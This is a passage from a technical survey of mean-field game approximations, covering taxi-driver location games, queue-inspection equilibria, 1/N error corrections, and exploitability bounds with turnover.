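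m(m−1)/(2K).

With 20 visits and a thousand locations, this is 0.19, so most agents never see the same place twice. That makes the step from the finite system to the infinite one plausible.

With twelve locations the number is about 16, or about 14 if we assume that a move never ends where it began. After 20 visits a driver has seen about ten of Manhattan's twelve regions, some of them several times. The equilibrium that Yang and colleagues computed for Manhattan therefore depends on an untested step.

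The untested step matters only for the two cases in which the commission depends on demand, because a uniform rise in the commission leaves drivers' choices unchanged in the finite game as well.

### When repeated visits do little harm

A return visit matters less if the location's state depends little on its state at the earlier visit. Demand in the Manhattan example loses this dependence quickly. With the rates that Yang and colleagues assume, the correlation between demand in a region now and t days later is e^(−0.78t), which is 0.21 after two days and 0.02 after five. A driver who moved every day would take twelve days on average to return to the same region.

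Crowds can last longer. If drivers hardly ever move, a crowd disperses only through turnover, and with a mean lifetime of 200 days, an overcrowded region would still be overcrowded months later. If drivers move often, crowds disperse within days, but drivers also return sooner. Shorter lifetimes help with both problems because they disperse crowds faster and leave each driver less time for repeated visits.

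Forgetting could fail if disturbances multiply. When a location is at its threshold, one extra agent can change everyone's decision there, and each agent who leaves as a result disturbs another location. If every disturbance causes more than one new disturbance before it dies out, small differences will spread through the system. Turnover alone cannot rule this out when agents live long, because a disturbance can then last for many decisions.

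For Manhattan, a limit with twelve fixed regions and a growing number of drivers might be more suitable. If 4,800 drivers scattered at random, the number in a region would typically vary by only about 5%. Demand is much less predictable, since the number of regions with high demand averages four with a standard deviation of 1.6. Adding drivers would not reduce this variation, because it affects all the drivers in a region together. The game would then resemble those with common shocks that Bergin and Bernhardt studied, and the value of moving would change with conditions across the city.

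### Lifetimes that depend on what agents do

Bidders and drivers both leave by chance. *Multiple-Population Discrete-Time Mean Field Games with Discounted and Total Payoffs* (Więcek, 2023) allows the probability of leaving to depend on an agent's state, her action and the distribution of the population. Time is discrete, and there may be several populations with different payoffs. Each agent's total payoff is the undiscounted sum of her payoffs until she enters a state that represents death. Leaving that state represents the birth of a new agent who replaces the dead one.

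Więcek proves that a stationary equilibrium exists if payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous and no strategy lets agents live too long. With finitely many states and actions, the last condition means that there is a fixed number of periods within which every agent dies with probability at least some fixed p₀ > 0, whatever strategies the players use. This holds if the survival probability is a constant below 1, but fails if agents can live forever by playing cautiously.

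The proof turns the total payoff into a discounted one. If payoffs are bounded, let L(s) be the longest expected remaining lifetime that an agent in state s can achieve, and let L be an upper bound on L(s). Więcek divides the payoffs in each state by L(s), adjusts the transition probabilities to match, and obtains a decision problem with discount factor

1 − 1/L.

If agents survive each decision with the same probability γ, then L = 1/(1−γ) and the discount factor is γ, as in the equivalence between mortal and immortal agents described at the start. The general construction also applies when that equivalence fails, for example because agents are more likely to quit when their surroundings are crowded.

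Więcek's 2024 companion paper, which has the same main title, returns to games with finitely many players. It proves that for every ε > 0 and every fixed time T, if all the populations are large enough, no player can gain more than ε at any time up to T by deviating from the equilibrium strategy. The theorem requires payoffs and transition probabilities to be continuous in the population distribution, uniformly across states and actions. The equilibrium strategy must also be continuous in the player's state, and the players' initial states must be random and independent. The theorem covers only deviations that depend on the time and the player's own current state, not on her earlier history or other players' states. Like the auction theorem, it gives no rate of convergence.

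The theorem does not supply the missing proof for moving agents. In Więcek's finite games, each player's influence on the others shrinks as the population grows, and players' states change independently of one another given the population's distribution. Neither is true when the number of locations grows with the number of agents. The theorem is better suited to a fixed set of locations with constant resources, where payoffs depend on the share of all agents at each location.

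In *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, Iijima and Oyama study another game with turnover, where newcomers choose an action when they arrive and keep it for life. As the population grows, the actual distribution of actions comes close to its mean-field path, and Iijima and Oyama prove that the approximation is equally precise for all equilibria. Their key assumption is that agents receive only imperfect signals about what others have chosen, whereas Yang and colleagues' agents know exactly how many others share their location.

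### Players who leave without replacement

If nobody replaces the players who leave, the population shrinks and there may be no steady state. Więcek's framework includes this case, since it allows death to be permanent and strategies to depend on time. Campi and Fischer (2016), in *N-Player Games and Mean Field Games with Absorption*, study a version in continuous time with a fixed end date. Each player controls the movement of her own state and drops out when it leaves a given region. For instance, a firm might default when its assets fall below a certain level. The remaining players respond only to the average among themselves.

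Campi and Fischer show that a mean-field equilibrium exists if random noise affects each player's movement in every direction. If the equilibrium strategy is also continuous in the player's state, it is nearly optimal in games with many players, and the error tends to zero as the number of players grows. They also construct a game without noise in which the mean-field strategy varies smoothly with the state but does not become nearly optimal, however many players there are. In comparable games where nobody drops out, the approximation holds even without noise.

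Their example is technical, but a simpler one shows how such a failure can happen. Each player starts at distance 1 from an exit and can move towards it at a speed of up to 1. She also has a fixed label of +1 or −1, set by a fair coin toss, and the average label of the players still in the game is added to everyone's speed. Leaving by time 1 earns a reward of 1, and moving at full speed until then costs 0.7.

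In the limiting game the average label is zero. A player who moves at full speed reaches the exit exactly at time 1 and gets a payoff of 0.3, so this is the best strategy. With N players, the average label is negative about half of the time, and she then just misses the exit and gets −0.7. Her expected payoff is about 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so she would do better not to move. The possible gain from deviating therefore stays near 0.2 as N grows, although the error in the average label shrinks to zero.

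Noise in the player's own movement removes this difficulty, because her chance of reaching the exit in time then changes gradually with her speed, and a small error in the average label affects it only slightly. The problem also doesn't arise in Yang and colleagues' model, because drivers there have the same chance of leaving the system everywhere. If drivers instead quit on the day their savings ran out, a small error in predicted earnings could change whether they stayed.

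## Customers choosing among queues

Unlike drivers and bidders, who make many decisions before they leave the system, a customer who joins a queue makes only one and leaves for good once served. In *The Supermarket Game*, Xu and Hajek (2013) study customers who decide how many queues to inspect before joining one. They prove that a mean-field equilibrium of this game is nearly optimal when there are many queues. Their proof gives no rate, but other researchers have shown that, when customers follow a fixed rule, averages in such systems differ from the limit by order 1/N. That result is also quite informative about exploitability in this game.

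### How many queues to inspect

Here N is the number of servers, each with its own queue. Customers arrive at random at a total rate of Nλ, where the load λ is less than 1. Service times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one unit of time. Each server takes customers in order of arrival.

An arriving customer cannot see any queue without inspecting it. She chooses a number L between 1 and some maximum, inspects L queues at random and joins the shortest, breaking ties at random. If waiting costs 1 per unit of time and each inspection costs s, her expected cost is

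E[W] + sL,

where W is the time from her arrival to the end of her service. Xu and Hajek have in mind, among other things, wireless devices that look for a free frequency band and users of cloud computing who look for a fast server.

Turnover is complete in this model, since each customer decides only once. But departures and arrivals do not match one for one, so the number of customers in the system varies. Customers also stay longer when the system is crowded, whereas the drivers' survival probability did not depend on crowding. Xu and Hajek point out that this is not a game with N players, because the stream of customers is endless.

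### Queue lengths in the limit

Let r(k) be the fraction of queues that hold at least k customers, including the one in service. As N grows, queue lengths become independent of one another. Suppose everyone inspects L queues. A new customer takes position k or a later one if all L queues already hold at least k−1 customers, which has probability r(k−1)^L. Customers therefore enter these positions at rate λr(k−1)^L per server. The number of customers in them falls by one whenever a queue with at least k customers completes a service, which happens at rate r(k). In a steady state the two rates are equal, so

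r(0) = 1 and r(k) = λr(k−1)^L.

For L = 1 the solution is r(k) = λ^k, and for L = 2 it is r(k) = λ^(2^k − 1). With a load of 0.9, the two cases look like this:

| | Everyone inspects one queue | Everyone inspects two |
|---|---|---|
| Queues with at least 1 customer | 90% | 90% |
| At least 2 | 81% | 73% |
| At least 3 | 73% | 48% |
| At least 4 | 66% | 21% |
| At least 5 | 59% | 4% |
| At least 6 | 53% | 0.1% |
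| Average number per queue | 9 | 2.35 |
| Average time in the system | 10 | 2.61 |

The servers are busy 90% of the time in both cases, but inspecting a second queue cuts the average time by almost three quarters. Computer scientists call this effect the power of two choices. If every customer inspected a third queue, the average time would fall only from 2.61 to 2.03.

### What a second inspection is worth

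Customers may also randomise. If a fraction μ(L) of them inspect L queues, the same argument gives

r(k) = λ Σ μ(L) r(k−1)^L.

One customer who inspects ℓ queues finds at least k people ahead of her in the shortest of them with probability r(k)^ℓ. Her expected time in the system, including her own service, is therefore

W(ℓ, μ) = 1 + r(1)^ℓ + r(2)^ℓ + …

A mean-field equilibrium is a strategy μ that minimises the average of W(ℓ, μ) + sℓ, given the queue lengths that μ itself produces. Each further inspection saves less time than the one before, so a best response either uses a single number of inspections ℓ or randomises between two consecutive numbers.

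Suppose the load is 0.9 and customers can inspect one queue or two. If everyone else inspects one, a second inspection reduces a customer's expected time from 10 to 5.26, a saving of 4.74. If everyone else inspects two, the second inspection saves only 0.74, because the queues are already short and even. Everyone therefore inspects one queue if s is above 4.74, and two if s is below 0.74.

Between these values customers must randomise. For s = 1, about 68% of them inspect two queues in equilibrium. Those who inspect one queue spend 3.87 units of time in the system and the others spend 2.87, so everyone's total cost, including inspections, is 4.87. If all customers inspected two queues, the total cost would fall to 4.61. But the second inspection would then shorten a customer's time in the system by only 0.74, less than its cost of 1, so she would skip it.

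More generally, Xu and Hajek prove that inspections by some customers shorten everyone else's expected wait in the limiting model. Customers ignore this benefit to others, so they never inspect more queues in equilibrium than would be best for them as a group.

### When there are several equilibria

An equilibrium exists for every load below 1. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and is much shorter than the one for drivers, because a strategy is a probability distribution over finitely many numbers and costs vary continuously with that distribution.

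Xu and Hajek prove that the equilibrium is unique if λ² ≤ 1/2, that is, for loads up to about 0.71. When a customer already inspects L queues, one more inspection saves her

Σ r(k)^L (1 − r(k)).

The term for k is the probability that the first L queues all hold at least k customers and the next one does not. It increases with r(k) as long as r(k) is below L/(L+1). This condition always holds at loads up to 0.71, because r(k) is then at most 1/2 for every k ≥ 2. When other customers inspect more queues, r(k) falls, which makes inspecting less valuable to each customer. There cannot be two different equilibria, because customers would have to inspect more in the one where inspecting is less valuable.

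At very high loads, the effect can reverse. If almost every queue holds at least two customers, inspecting another queue rarely reveals a shorter one. When other customers inspect more queues, short queues become more common, and looking for them can become more worthwhile.

Xu and Hajek also give a necessary and sufficient condition for the equilibrium to be unique for all costs, given the load and the maximum number of inspections. For each L below the maximum, the value to a customer of inspecting L+1 queues instead of L must fall steadily as the other customers switch from L to L+1. Their calculations indicate that this holds at a load of 0.99. It fails at a load of 0.999 with up to 25 inspections. In that case, with s = 0.0148, there is an equilibrium for each number from 19 to 24 in which everyone inspects that many queues. For each neighbouring pair of these numbers, there is also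 an equilibrium in which customers randomise between the two.

The formula for r(k) gives a total cost per customer of about 2.95 when everyone inspects 19 queues and 2.88 when everyone inspects 24, so even in this extreme case the choice of equilibrium changes costs by only about 2%. When customers can inspect at most two queues, Xu and Hajek found no sign of multiple equilibria at any load they tried, up to 0.999, and they conjecture that the equilibrium is always unique in that case.

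The analysis also covers customers who differ in how much they mind waiting. Those with higher waiting costs inspect at least as many queues as those with lower costs, and an equilibrium exists in which nobody randomises. Whether this version has a unique equilibrium is an open question, even at low loads.

### What happens with finitely many queues

Xu and Hajek first prove propagation of chaos in the steady state of the finite system, the step that is missing for drivers. It holds whenever all customers use the same strategy, and the distribution of each queue's length then approaches the limiting distribution.

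The proof combines three facts. Over any fixed period, the finite system follows the limiting equations more closely as N grows. The solution of these equations approaches the same steady state from every starting point with a finite average queue length. Each finite system also settles into a single long-run distribution. The argument for this last fact compares two systems with the same arrival times and service completions, one with more inspections than the other. The system with more inspections never has more customers in total, and its queues are more even. The argument can therefore compare any strategy with the case in which everyone inspects one queue, where each queue behaves like an ordinary single-server queue.

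A customer's expected cost therefore converges to its limiting value for every number of inspections she might choose. So for any ε > 0, the mean-field strategy is an ε-Nash equilibrium if N is large enough.

The order of service makes this last step easy, because a customer is affected only by people who arrived before her, and they cannot react to her choice. Her choice affects only those who come later, and she never meets them in another queue. The queue lengths when everyone uses the equilibrium strategy are therefore enough to determine her payoff from deviating. By contrast, a driver who deviates can change the crowd she will face at her next decision.

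If every customer inspects only one queue, the mean-field approximation is exact. Random arrivals that split at random among the servers form independent streams, so for every N the queues are independent and each has the limiting distribution. If inspecting one queue is an equilibrium in the limit, it is also an exact equilibrium in every finite system.

Small systems can still behave differently from the limit. In Xu and Hajek's two-server example, a customer who inspects both queues spends an average time of 1/(1−λ²) in the system if everyone else inspects one. She spends longer if everyone else also inspects both, because they then compete with her for the shorter queue. In the limit, by contrast, more inspection by others always helps her. More inspection by others never hurts a customer who inspects only one queue, whatever the number of servers.

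### Why averages are accurate to order 1/N

Other papers study how fast a system approaches its limit as N grows when everyone follows a fixed rule. Ying (2016) gave the first rate for the power of two choices, where customers always inspect two queues. The mean-square distance between the steady state and its limit is at most of order (log N)³(log log N)²/N, so typical fluctuations are at most of order 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. *Expected Values Estimated via Mean-Field Approximation are 1/N-Accurate* (Gast, 2017) shows that the error in averages is smaller, of order 1/N.

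These results use Stein's method, a technique for bounding the distance between two probability distributions. Let X be the vector of fractions r(1), r(2) and so on in the finite system, π its value in the limiting steady state, and h(X) the quantity of interest, such as the average queue length. For each possible state x, let G(x) be the integral of h − h(π) over all future time when the limiting equations start at x. As the limiting system evolves, the time already passed drops out of the integral, so G changes at rate −(h(x) − h(π)) when the state is x.

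In the finite system, each arrival or departure changes X by 1/N, and such events happen at a rate proportional to N. To first order, G changes on average as it does in the limiting system. The second-order terms are proportional to the square of the step, 1/N², and after multiplication by the rate of events they are of order 1/N. In the steady state the average change in G is zero, so

E[h(X)] − h(π) is of order 1/N.

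The argument requires stability, since G is finite only if the limiting system returns to π fast enough from every starting point. It also requires the rates of change and h to be smooth, since otherwise the second-order terms might not exist. Smoothness matters here as it did in the two-road example, where a kink slowed the convergence rate to 1/√N.

### Correcting the limit

Gast and Van Houdt (2017), in *A Refined Mean Field Approximation*, go further and calculate the coefficient of 1/N. Adding this term to the limit gives what they call the refined mean-field approximation. The idea is easiest to see with a single variable X. Suppose that near π its average rate of change is

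−a(X − π) + ½b(X − π)²,

and that random events add variance at rate q/N. The variance of X then settles at about q/(2aN). In the steady state the average rate of change must be zero, so the mean of X differs from π by

(b/2a) × Var(X) = bq/(4a²N).

With many variables, a and b become matrices of first and second derivatives, and the variances and covariances solve a system of linear equations. The computation takes less than a second even for a thousand variables. If the rates are smooth enough, the remaining error is of order 1/N².

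Gast and Van Houdt compared both approximations with simulations in which every customer inspects two queues. In their basic version, a customer may pick the same queue twice, which makes no difference in the limit.

| Load | Servers | Average queue length in simulation | Mean-field limit | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 1.219 | 1.130 | 1.215 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.804 | 2.353 | 2.751 |
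| 0.9 | 100 | 2.393 | 2.353 | 2.393 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 4.295 | 3.214 | 4.102 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 3.305 | 3.214 | 3.303 |

With ten servers and a load of 0.95, the limit is 25% too low and the corrected value is 4.5% too low. In another load-balancing model with ten servers, the correction raises the estimate from 1.636 to 2.295, compared with a simulated value of 2.304.

The error grows as the load approaches 1. According to Gast and Van Houdt's numerical fit, the correction is close to

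λ²/(2(1−λ)N).

A server under high load has little spare capacity, so a queue that has grown by chance takes a long time to shrink. Similarly, slow turnover in the drivers' game makes an accidental crowd last longer. The correction also improves estimates of rare events only slightly. With 50 servers and a load of 0.95, it reproduces the overall distribution of queue lengths almost perfectly but gives inaccurate probabilities for very long queues.

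Queues can grow without limit, so no fixed time is long enough for the system to return to normal from every starting state. Gast and Van Houdt therefore sketch an extension of their theorem that requires stability only within a bounded region, provided the system leaves that region rarely enough. Hairi, Liu and Ying (2021) note that the load must also stay below 1 in the limit.

### Servers or agents that differ

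These results are for identical servers. For systems whose objects differ, Allmeier and Gast showed that a similar correction reduces the error from order 1/n to order 1/n². Their theorem applies to each object's probabilities over a fixed period.

Accurate probabilities for each agent do not guarantee an accurate prediction of the population's distribution over states. *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (Ying, 2026) illustrates this with agents that all copy the same coin toss. Each agent shows heads with probability 1/2, but the share of heads in the population is always 0 or 1. Ying proves that the steady-state mean-square error in the population's distribution is of order 1/N for N heterogeneous agents. This result requires stability, and a change in one agent's state must have only a small total effect on the population's later path.

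A second paper from November 2026, *Second-Order Steady-State Approximation of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (Ying, 2026), extends this to averages. It proves that their error is also of order 1/N and derives the correction. The error left after the correction is smaller than order 1/N, and is of order N^(−3/2) under a stronger smoothness condition. One system that meets the conditions has non-identical servers that hold at most two customers each, and every customer inspects two servers.

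### From queue lengths to exploitability

These theorems assume that every customer follows the rule. As in the general argument at the start, bounding exploitability also requires an error bound for each possible deviation.

The same theorems can give such bounds for the supermarket game. The expected time of a customer who inspects ℓ queues depends only on the queue lengths that the other customers produce, and it is a smooth function of the fractions r(k). If the limiting system is stable under the equilibrium strategy, the error in this expected time should be of order 1/N for each ℓ. With finitely many choices of ℓ, exploitability should also be of order 1/N. Xu and Hajek do not state this rate.

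When everyone inspects two queues, we can calculate exploitability from the simulations. Let m be the average queue length. A customer who inspects only one queue joins a random one and spends 1 + m in the system on average. The others spend m/λ, since the average number of customers equals the arrival rate times the average time they stay. The second inspection is therefore worth

1 + m − m/λ.

With a load of 0.9 and a maximum of two inspections, this is 0.739 in the limit, so everyone inspects two queues in equilibrium if s is at most 0.739. In the finite system the second inspection is worth slightly less. If s is exactly 0.739, a customer can gain by skipping it:

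| Servers | Average time in the system | Value of the second inspection | Exploitability at s = 0.739 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.12 | 0.688 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 2.85 | 0.715 | 0.024 |
| 50 | 2.70 | 0.730 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 2.66 | 0.734 | 0.004 |
| Limit | 2.61 | 0.739 | 0 |

This is the worst case among the values of s for which everyone inspects two queues in the limit. With ten servers, exploitability is zero if s is below 0.688.

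The limit underestimates the average time with ten servers by 0.50, but a customer can gain at most 0.05. Waits are longer than predicted whether she inspects one queue or two, and most of the error cancels when she compares them. The same happens at other loads. If we insert Gast and Van Houdt's approximate correction into the formula above, the largest possible gain in a large system is about

λ/(2N).

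The factor 1/(1−λ) no longer appears. Close to full load, the mean-field limit can therefore predict waiting times poorly and still be a good guide to how many queues customers should inspect.

When drivers use fixed thresholds, the fractions of locations in each condition change at smooth rates. If the limiting system were proved stable, the methods for queues might therefore show that the mean-field values of these fractions are accurate to order 1/K, where K is the number of locations. That result would not show how much a driver could gain by deviating, because one driver among thousands hardly affects the fractions, whatever she does. Determining her possible gain would require a bound on her payoff over her whole lifetime, for every strategy she might use.

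## A game in which small random differences grow

Yardim and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for games in which agents move among a fixed, finite set of states. The bounds apply to an agent's total earnings over the game and shrink at the rate 1/√N, but the constant multiplying 1/√N can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Yardim and colleagues also construct a six-state game in which this exponential growth is unavoidable, because a tiny random imbalance in the population grows until every agent is in the same place. Turnover counteracts the growth of the imbalance, because newcomers do not share the imbalance of the agents they replace.

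### How errors carry over

All agents start in random states, drawn independently. At each step an agent earns a payoff between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state. Her payoff and her chances of moving may depend on the population distribution, as long as a change in the distribution changes them at most proportionally. The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their fractions of agents in each state. Let L be the largest factor by which the population map can increase this distance in one step. The map is non-expansive if L is at most 1.

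Suppose the game lasts H steps and all N agents use the mean-field strategy, which may change over time. Its exploitability is then at most of order

H²(1 − L^H)/((1 − L)√N),

or H³/√N if L = 1. For a game of 20 steps, in which an agent can earn at most 20, the bound falls to 1 at the following numbers of agents if we ignore constants:

| L | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 640,000 |
| 1 | 64 million |
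| 1.1 | 525 million |
| 2 | 180 million billion |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a particular game may need far fewer agents.

The proof follows e_h, the expected distance between the actual population and the limiting one at step h. Because agents move at random, even a population that matched the limit exactly would miss it one step later, by at most c/√N on average, where c is about 1.25 times the number of states. The population map also carries the old error forward and multiplies it by at most L. Together,

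e_{h+1} ≤ L e_h + c/√N,

and therefore

e_h ≤ (1 + L + L² + … + L^h) c/√N.

An error in the population changes an agent's payoff directly, by an amount proportional to e_h. It also changes her chances of moving from one state to another, and these changes add up, so her own position at step h may be off by an amount proportional to e_0 + … + e_{h−1}. Summing over all H steps gives the factor H². An agent who deviates also shifts the population, but only by order 1/N per step. The same estimates hold for the mean-field strategy and for every deviation from it, so they bound exploitability.

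The theorem covers only deviations that depend on the time and the agent's own state. An agent who could see the whole population might do better, but the order of the bound stays the same. Let V_h(s) be the highest expected total payoff from step h onwards for an agent in state s in the limiting game. Whatever the agent knows in the finite game, her next payoff plus V_{h+1} at her next state exceeds V_h(s) on average by at most a constant times H times the current error in the population. Summing over H steps again gives a bound of order H² times the largest expected error.

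Later papers get smaller bounds by making stronger assumptions. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) proves approximate optimality for games in which the population affects payoffs but not movements. The other agents' paths are then independent, so an error at one step does not carry over to the next. If payoffs also change at most in proportion to changes in the population distribution, exploitability is of order H/√N, compared with H³/√N in the general theorem.

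*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) lets the population affect movements, and its bound grows only as H², where H is the horizon. But it rules out exponential error growth by assuming that H times the rate at which errors grow stays below a fixed number. If this number is 1, errors in a game of 100 steps can grow by at most 1% per step.

### Six states and a growing crowd

The counterexample of Yardim and colleagues has two sides, Left and Right, and each round takes two steps. In the first, an agent chooses action A or B and enters one of four further states, which records her side and her choice. In the second, she collects her payoff and moves to a side for the next round.

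An agent who chooses action A receives a payoff equal to the share of agents on her own side divided by the share on the larger side. Action B gives her the share on the other side, divided by the same amount. She therefore receives 1 if she chooses A on the larger side or B on the smaller side, and either action gives 1 when the sides are equal. A small bonus for choosing the less popular action on her side ensures that the game has only one mean-field equilibrium.

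Everyone then moves at random, regardless of her side and her choice. If a share x of the agents was on the left, each agent goes left with probability

1/2 + 8(x − 1/2),

or with probability 0 or 1 if this number falls outside the range from 0 to 1. In the limiting game, exactly half of the agents start on each side, and the split stays even forever. A and B then pay the same, and in equilibrium agents choose between them by tossing a fair coin.

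With finitely many agents, the initial split is slightly uneven. The standard deviation of the share on the left is 1/(2√N), and each round multiplies the difference from one half by about eight. The table follows games in which the left share starts one standard deviation above one half, ignoring the smaller random errors of later rounds. The last row shows how much an agent would gain in ten rounds by always choosing A, ignoring the small bonus.

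| Share of agents on the left | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |
| Round 2 | 90% | 54% | 50.4% |
| Round 3 | 100% | 82% | 53.2% |
| Round 4 | 100% | 100% | 75.6% |
| Round 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gain from always choosing A | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Once everybody is on the same side, A gives a payoff of 1 and B gives 0. An agent who keeps tossing a coin gets 1/2 per round on average, while one who always chooses A gets 1. She does not need to be told which side is crowded, because she is on it. Increasing the population from a hundred to a million delays the collapse by only two rounds.

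Yardim and colleagues prove that exploitability in this game is at least of order H unless N is at least of order 2^H. To allow for random errors in later rounds, the proof shows that the imbalance is likely to grow at least fivefold per round, compared with eightfold in the table. The proof's explicit constants are also cautious. With a million agents, they guarantee a positive gain only in games of more than about 115 steps, although the table shows a large gain after 20. Yardim and colleagues add that a more complicated game could raise the number of agents needed to almost L^H.

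No agent's choice of A or B affects where anyone goes, so the crowd forms regardless of the agents' strategies. It forms because the even split is unstable. The population map leaves an exactly even split unchanged but drives every other split further from even. The 1/N results for queues discussed earlier require the limiting system to return to its steady state after a disturbance, and this game fails that condition for every disturbance of the even split.

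The finite game also has a simple strategy that is nearly stable, but it differs from the one the limiting game suggests. Yardim and colleagues say their proof indicates that some strategy that does not change over time has an exploitability per step of at most order (log N)/H. Always choosing A is one such strategy, since large losses occur only before the crowd has formed.

### Games without a final step

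Yardim and colleagues also study stationary equilibria, in which agents discount the future by γ and the population starts at its steady distribution. If the population map is non-expansive, exploitability is at most of order

(1 − γ)^(−3)/√N.

The bound grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ) because each step adds a new sampling error and the map may not shrink the earlier ones. The error in the population after t steps is therefore proportional to t, and the error in an agent's own position is proportional to t². The discounted sum of t² is about 2/(1−γ)³. With a million agents and γ = 0.95, the bound is 8, ignoring constants, and the largest possible total payoff is 20. With the same number of agents and γ = 0.75, the bound is 0.06 and the largest possible total payoff is 4.

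A second version of the six-state game shows what can happen if the map is expansive. In the first version, having everyone on the left would also be a steady state. To rule this out, Yardim and colleagues reverse the movement, so that a crowd on the left sends most agents to the right. The even split is now the only steady state, but it is still unstable, and the crowd moves from side to side in growing swings. They also reduce the multiplier from eight to three, and their proof uses only that the imbalance at least doubles every two steps.

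An initial imbalance of order 1/√N then takes about log₂N steps to become large. From that point on, an agent can gain a substantial amount in every round, but discounting has reduced the weight of these gains to

γ^(log₂N) = N^(−log₂(1/γ)).

Exploitability is at least of this order for every γ between 1/√2 and 1. Ignoring constants, the values are:

| Number of agents | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.95 | For comparison, 1/√N |
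|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.26 | 0.0001 |

For γ = 0.95, the population must be about 12,000 times as large to halve the lower bound. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the bound does not shrink as the population grows.

In the published proof, the bonus for the less popular action becomes exponentially small as N grows, so the game is slightly different for each N. The bonus does not need to shrink. An agent's bonus depends on how many others on her side choose the opposite action. The others toss fair coins, so her expected bonus is the same for A and B and does not affect her choice. The lower bound therefore also limits how fast exploitability can fall in a single fixed game.

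### Turnover as damping

In these theorems γ only discounts the future. The same N agents play forever, and nothing interrupts the growth of an imbalance. A survival probability of γ gives each agent the same objective, as explained at the start, but it also changes the population. Yardim and colleagues do not consider this change. The extension of their proof below is this report's own derivation, not a published theorem.

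Suppose that after each step every agent leaves with probability 1−γ, independently of the others, and that a newcomer takes her place in a random state with a fixed distribution ν. The population map then becomes

Γ_γ(μ) = γΓ(μ) + (1−γ)ν.

For two populations μ and μ′ that use the same strategy, the newcomers cancel:

Γ_γ(μ) − Γ_γ(μ′) = γ[Γ(μ) − Γ(μ′)].

Turnover therefore lowers the map's constant from L to γL. Given the current population, agents still move independently of one another, so each step adds a sampling error of at most c/√N, as before. The recursion for the error becomes

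e_{t+1} ≤ γL e_t + c/√N.

If γL is below 1, the error is at most c/((1−γL)√N), however long the system runs. If γL equals 1, old errors no longer grow, but new ones keep accumulating. If γL is above 1, errors can still grow exponentially.

The rest of the proof carries over with two adjustments. The equilibrium must use the new map, so that μ\* = Γ_γ(μ\*, π\*), and payoffs count only while the agent survives. If γL is below 1, exploitability is then at most of order

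1/((1−γL)(1−γ)²√N).

For L = 1, this equals the (1−γ)^(−3)/√N in the original theorem. The derivation also requires newcomers to ignore the current population. If they preferred crowded states, for example, their choices would preserve part of the imbalance.

If L is above 1 but γL is below 1, errors grow more slowly than the discount factor shrinks, so discounting alone keeps the total loss of order 1/√N for agents who count their payoffs from the start of the game. The population itself still drifts away from the mean-field limit. With L = 1.04 and γ = 0.95, the bound on its error after 200 steps is about 66,000 c/√N without turnover. Turnover reduces the bound to 83 c/√N at any date, so the mean-field strategy still works well for agents who arrive late.

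If γL < 1, the population also has exactly one steady state for any given strategy, and a computer can find it by applying the map repeatedly. Yardim and colleagues prove that without such a condition, even finding a steady state for a given strategy can be PPAD-complete. This means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general finite game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

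Turnover at realistic rates offsets only weak amplification. A mean lifetime of 20 decisions offsets an L of up to 1.05, and one of 200 decisions offsets an L of up to 1.005. In the second six-state game, the imbalance triples every two steps. If newcomers start in the equilibrium distribution, turnover reduces this factor to 3γ², which is still 2.7 for γ = 0.95. The imbalance would die out only if γ were below 0.58, which means that agents would stay for fewer than 2.4 decisions on average.

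The closest published result concerns agents who take turns. In the model of Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, only a share b of the agents act at each step, and the others move passively. Each group has a constant that limits how much its movements can amplify differences in the population. Yang proves that exploitability is of order 1/√N if

b × (active constant) + (1−b) × (passive constant) < 1,

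along with other assumptions, one of which guarantees that the equilibrium is unique. In experiments with a resource selection game and a queueing game, the error also fell at this rate.

If passive agents restart from a fixed distribution, their constant is zero, and b has the same role as the survival probability. The condition then becomes γL < 1, with the active constant in place of L, so the bound can apply even if the active constant is 1 or more. Yang remarks that it never can, which is true if passive agents stay where they are. The theorem still does not describe turnover exactly, because an agent who restarts in Yang's model continues to collect payoffs.

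### Rules that react abruptly to the population

The mean-field strategies in these theorems depend on the time and an agent's own state. They do not respond to the actual population, because everyone can predict it in the limiting game. Agents in a finite system could instead use a rule that reacts to the population to correct for random errors as they occur, but that rule would become part of the population map. If the rule jumps at some point, no finite L exists.

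Bäuerle and Höfer (2023), in *Continuous-Time Mean Field Markov Decision Models*, give an example in which agents cooperate under a central controller. Each agent passes through one of two service lines, each with a first and a final stage. The first stage of each line shares its capacity with the final stage of the other. The controller gives the final stages priority as long as they hold at least 0.01% of all agents.

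In the limiting system, the share of agents in a final stage falls to 0.01% and can stay there while the remaining capacity serves the other line. When Bäuerle and Höfer simulated the rule with 1,400 agents, the two lines repeatedly blocked each other, so the system did not follow the limit. The 0.01% threshold corresponds to 0.14 agents, so a single agent in a final stage takes all the capacity it shares with the other line. The simulation stayed close to the limit when the controller instead followed a schedule computed in advance from the limiting problem. Bäuerle and Höfer prove that such schedules are nearly optimal in large systems, with an error of order 1/√N if rewards and rates of movement vary smoothly enough with the population.

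The comparison uses one run of each rule at a single population size. With a million agents, the threshold would be 100 agents, and the priority rule might perform better. The example still shows that a policy that reacts abruptly can be optimal in the limit but work badly in a system of more than a thousand agents.

The thresholds of taxi drivers are less dangerous when there are many small locations, because each driver then reacts to a whole number of neighbours, which is part of her own state, rather than to a share of the whole population. With twelve fixed regions and thousands of drivers, a threshold does make drivers respond abruptly to the population. Drivers who decide one at a time can stop leaving once the excess has gone, but if they all decided simultaneously, a slightly overcrowded region could empty at once.

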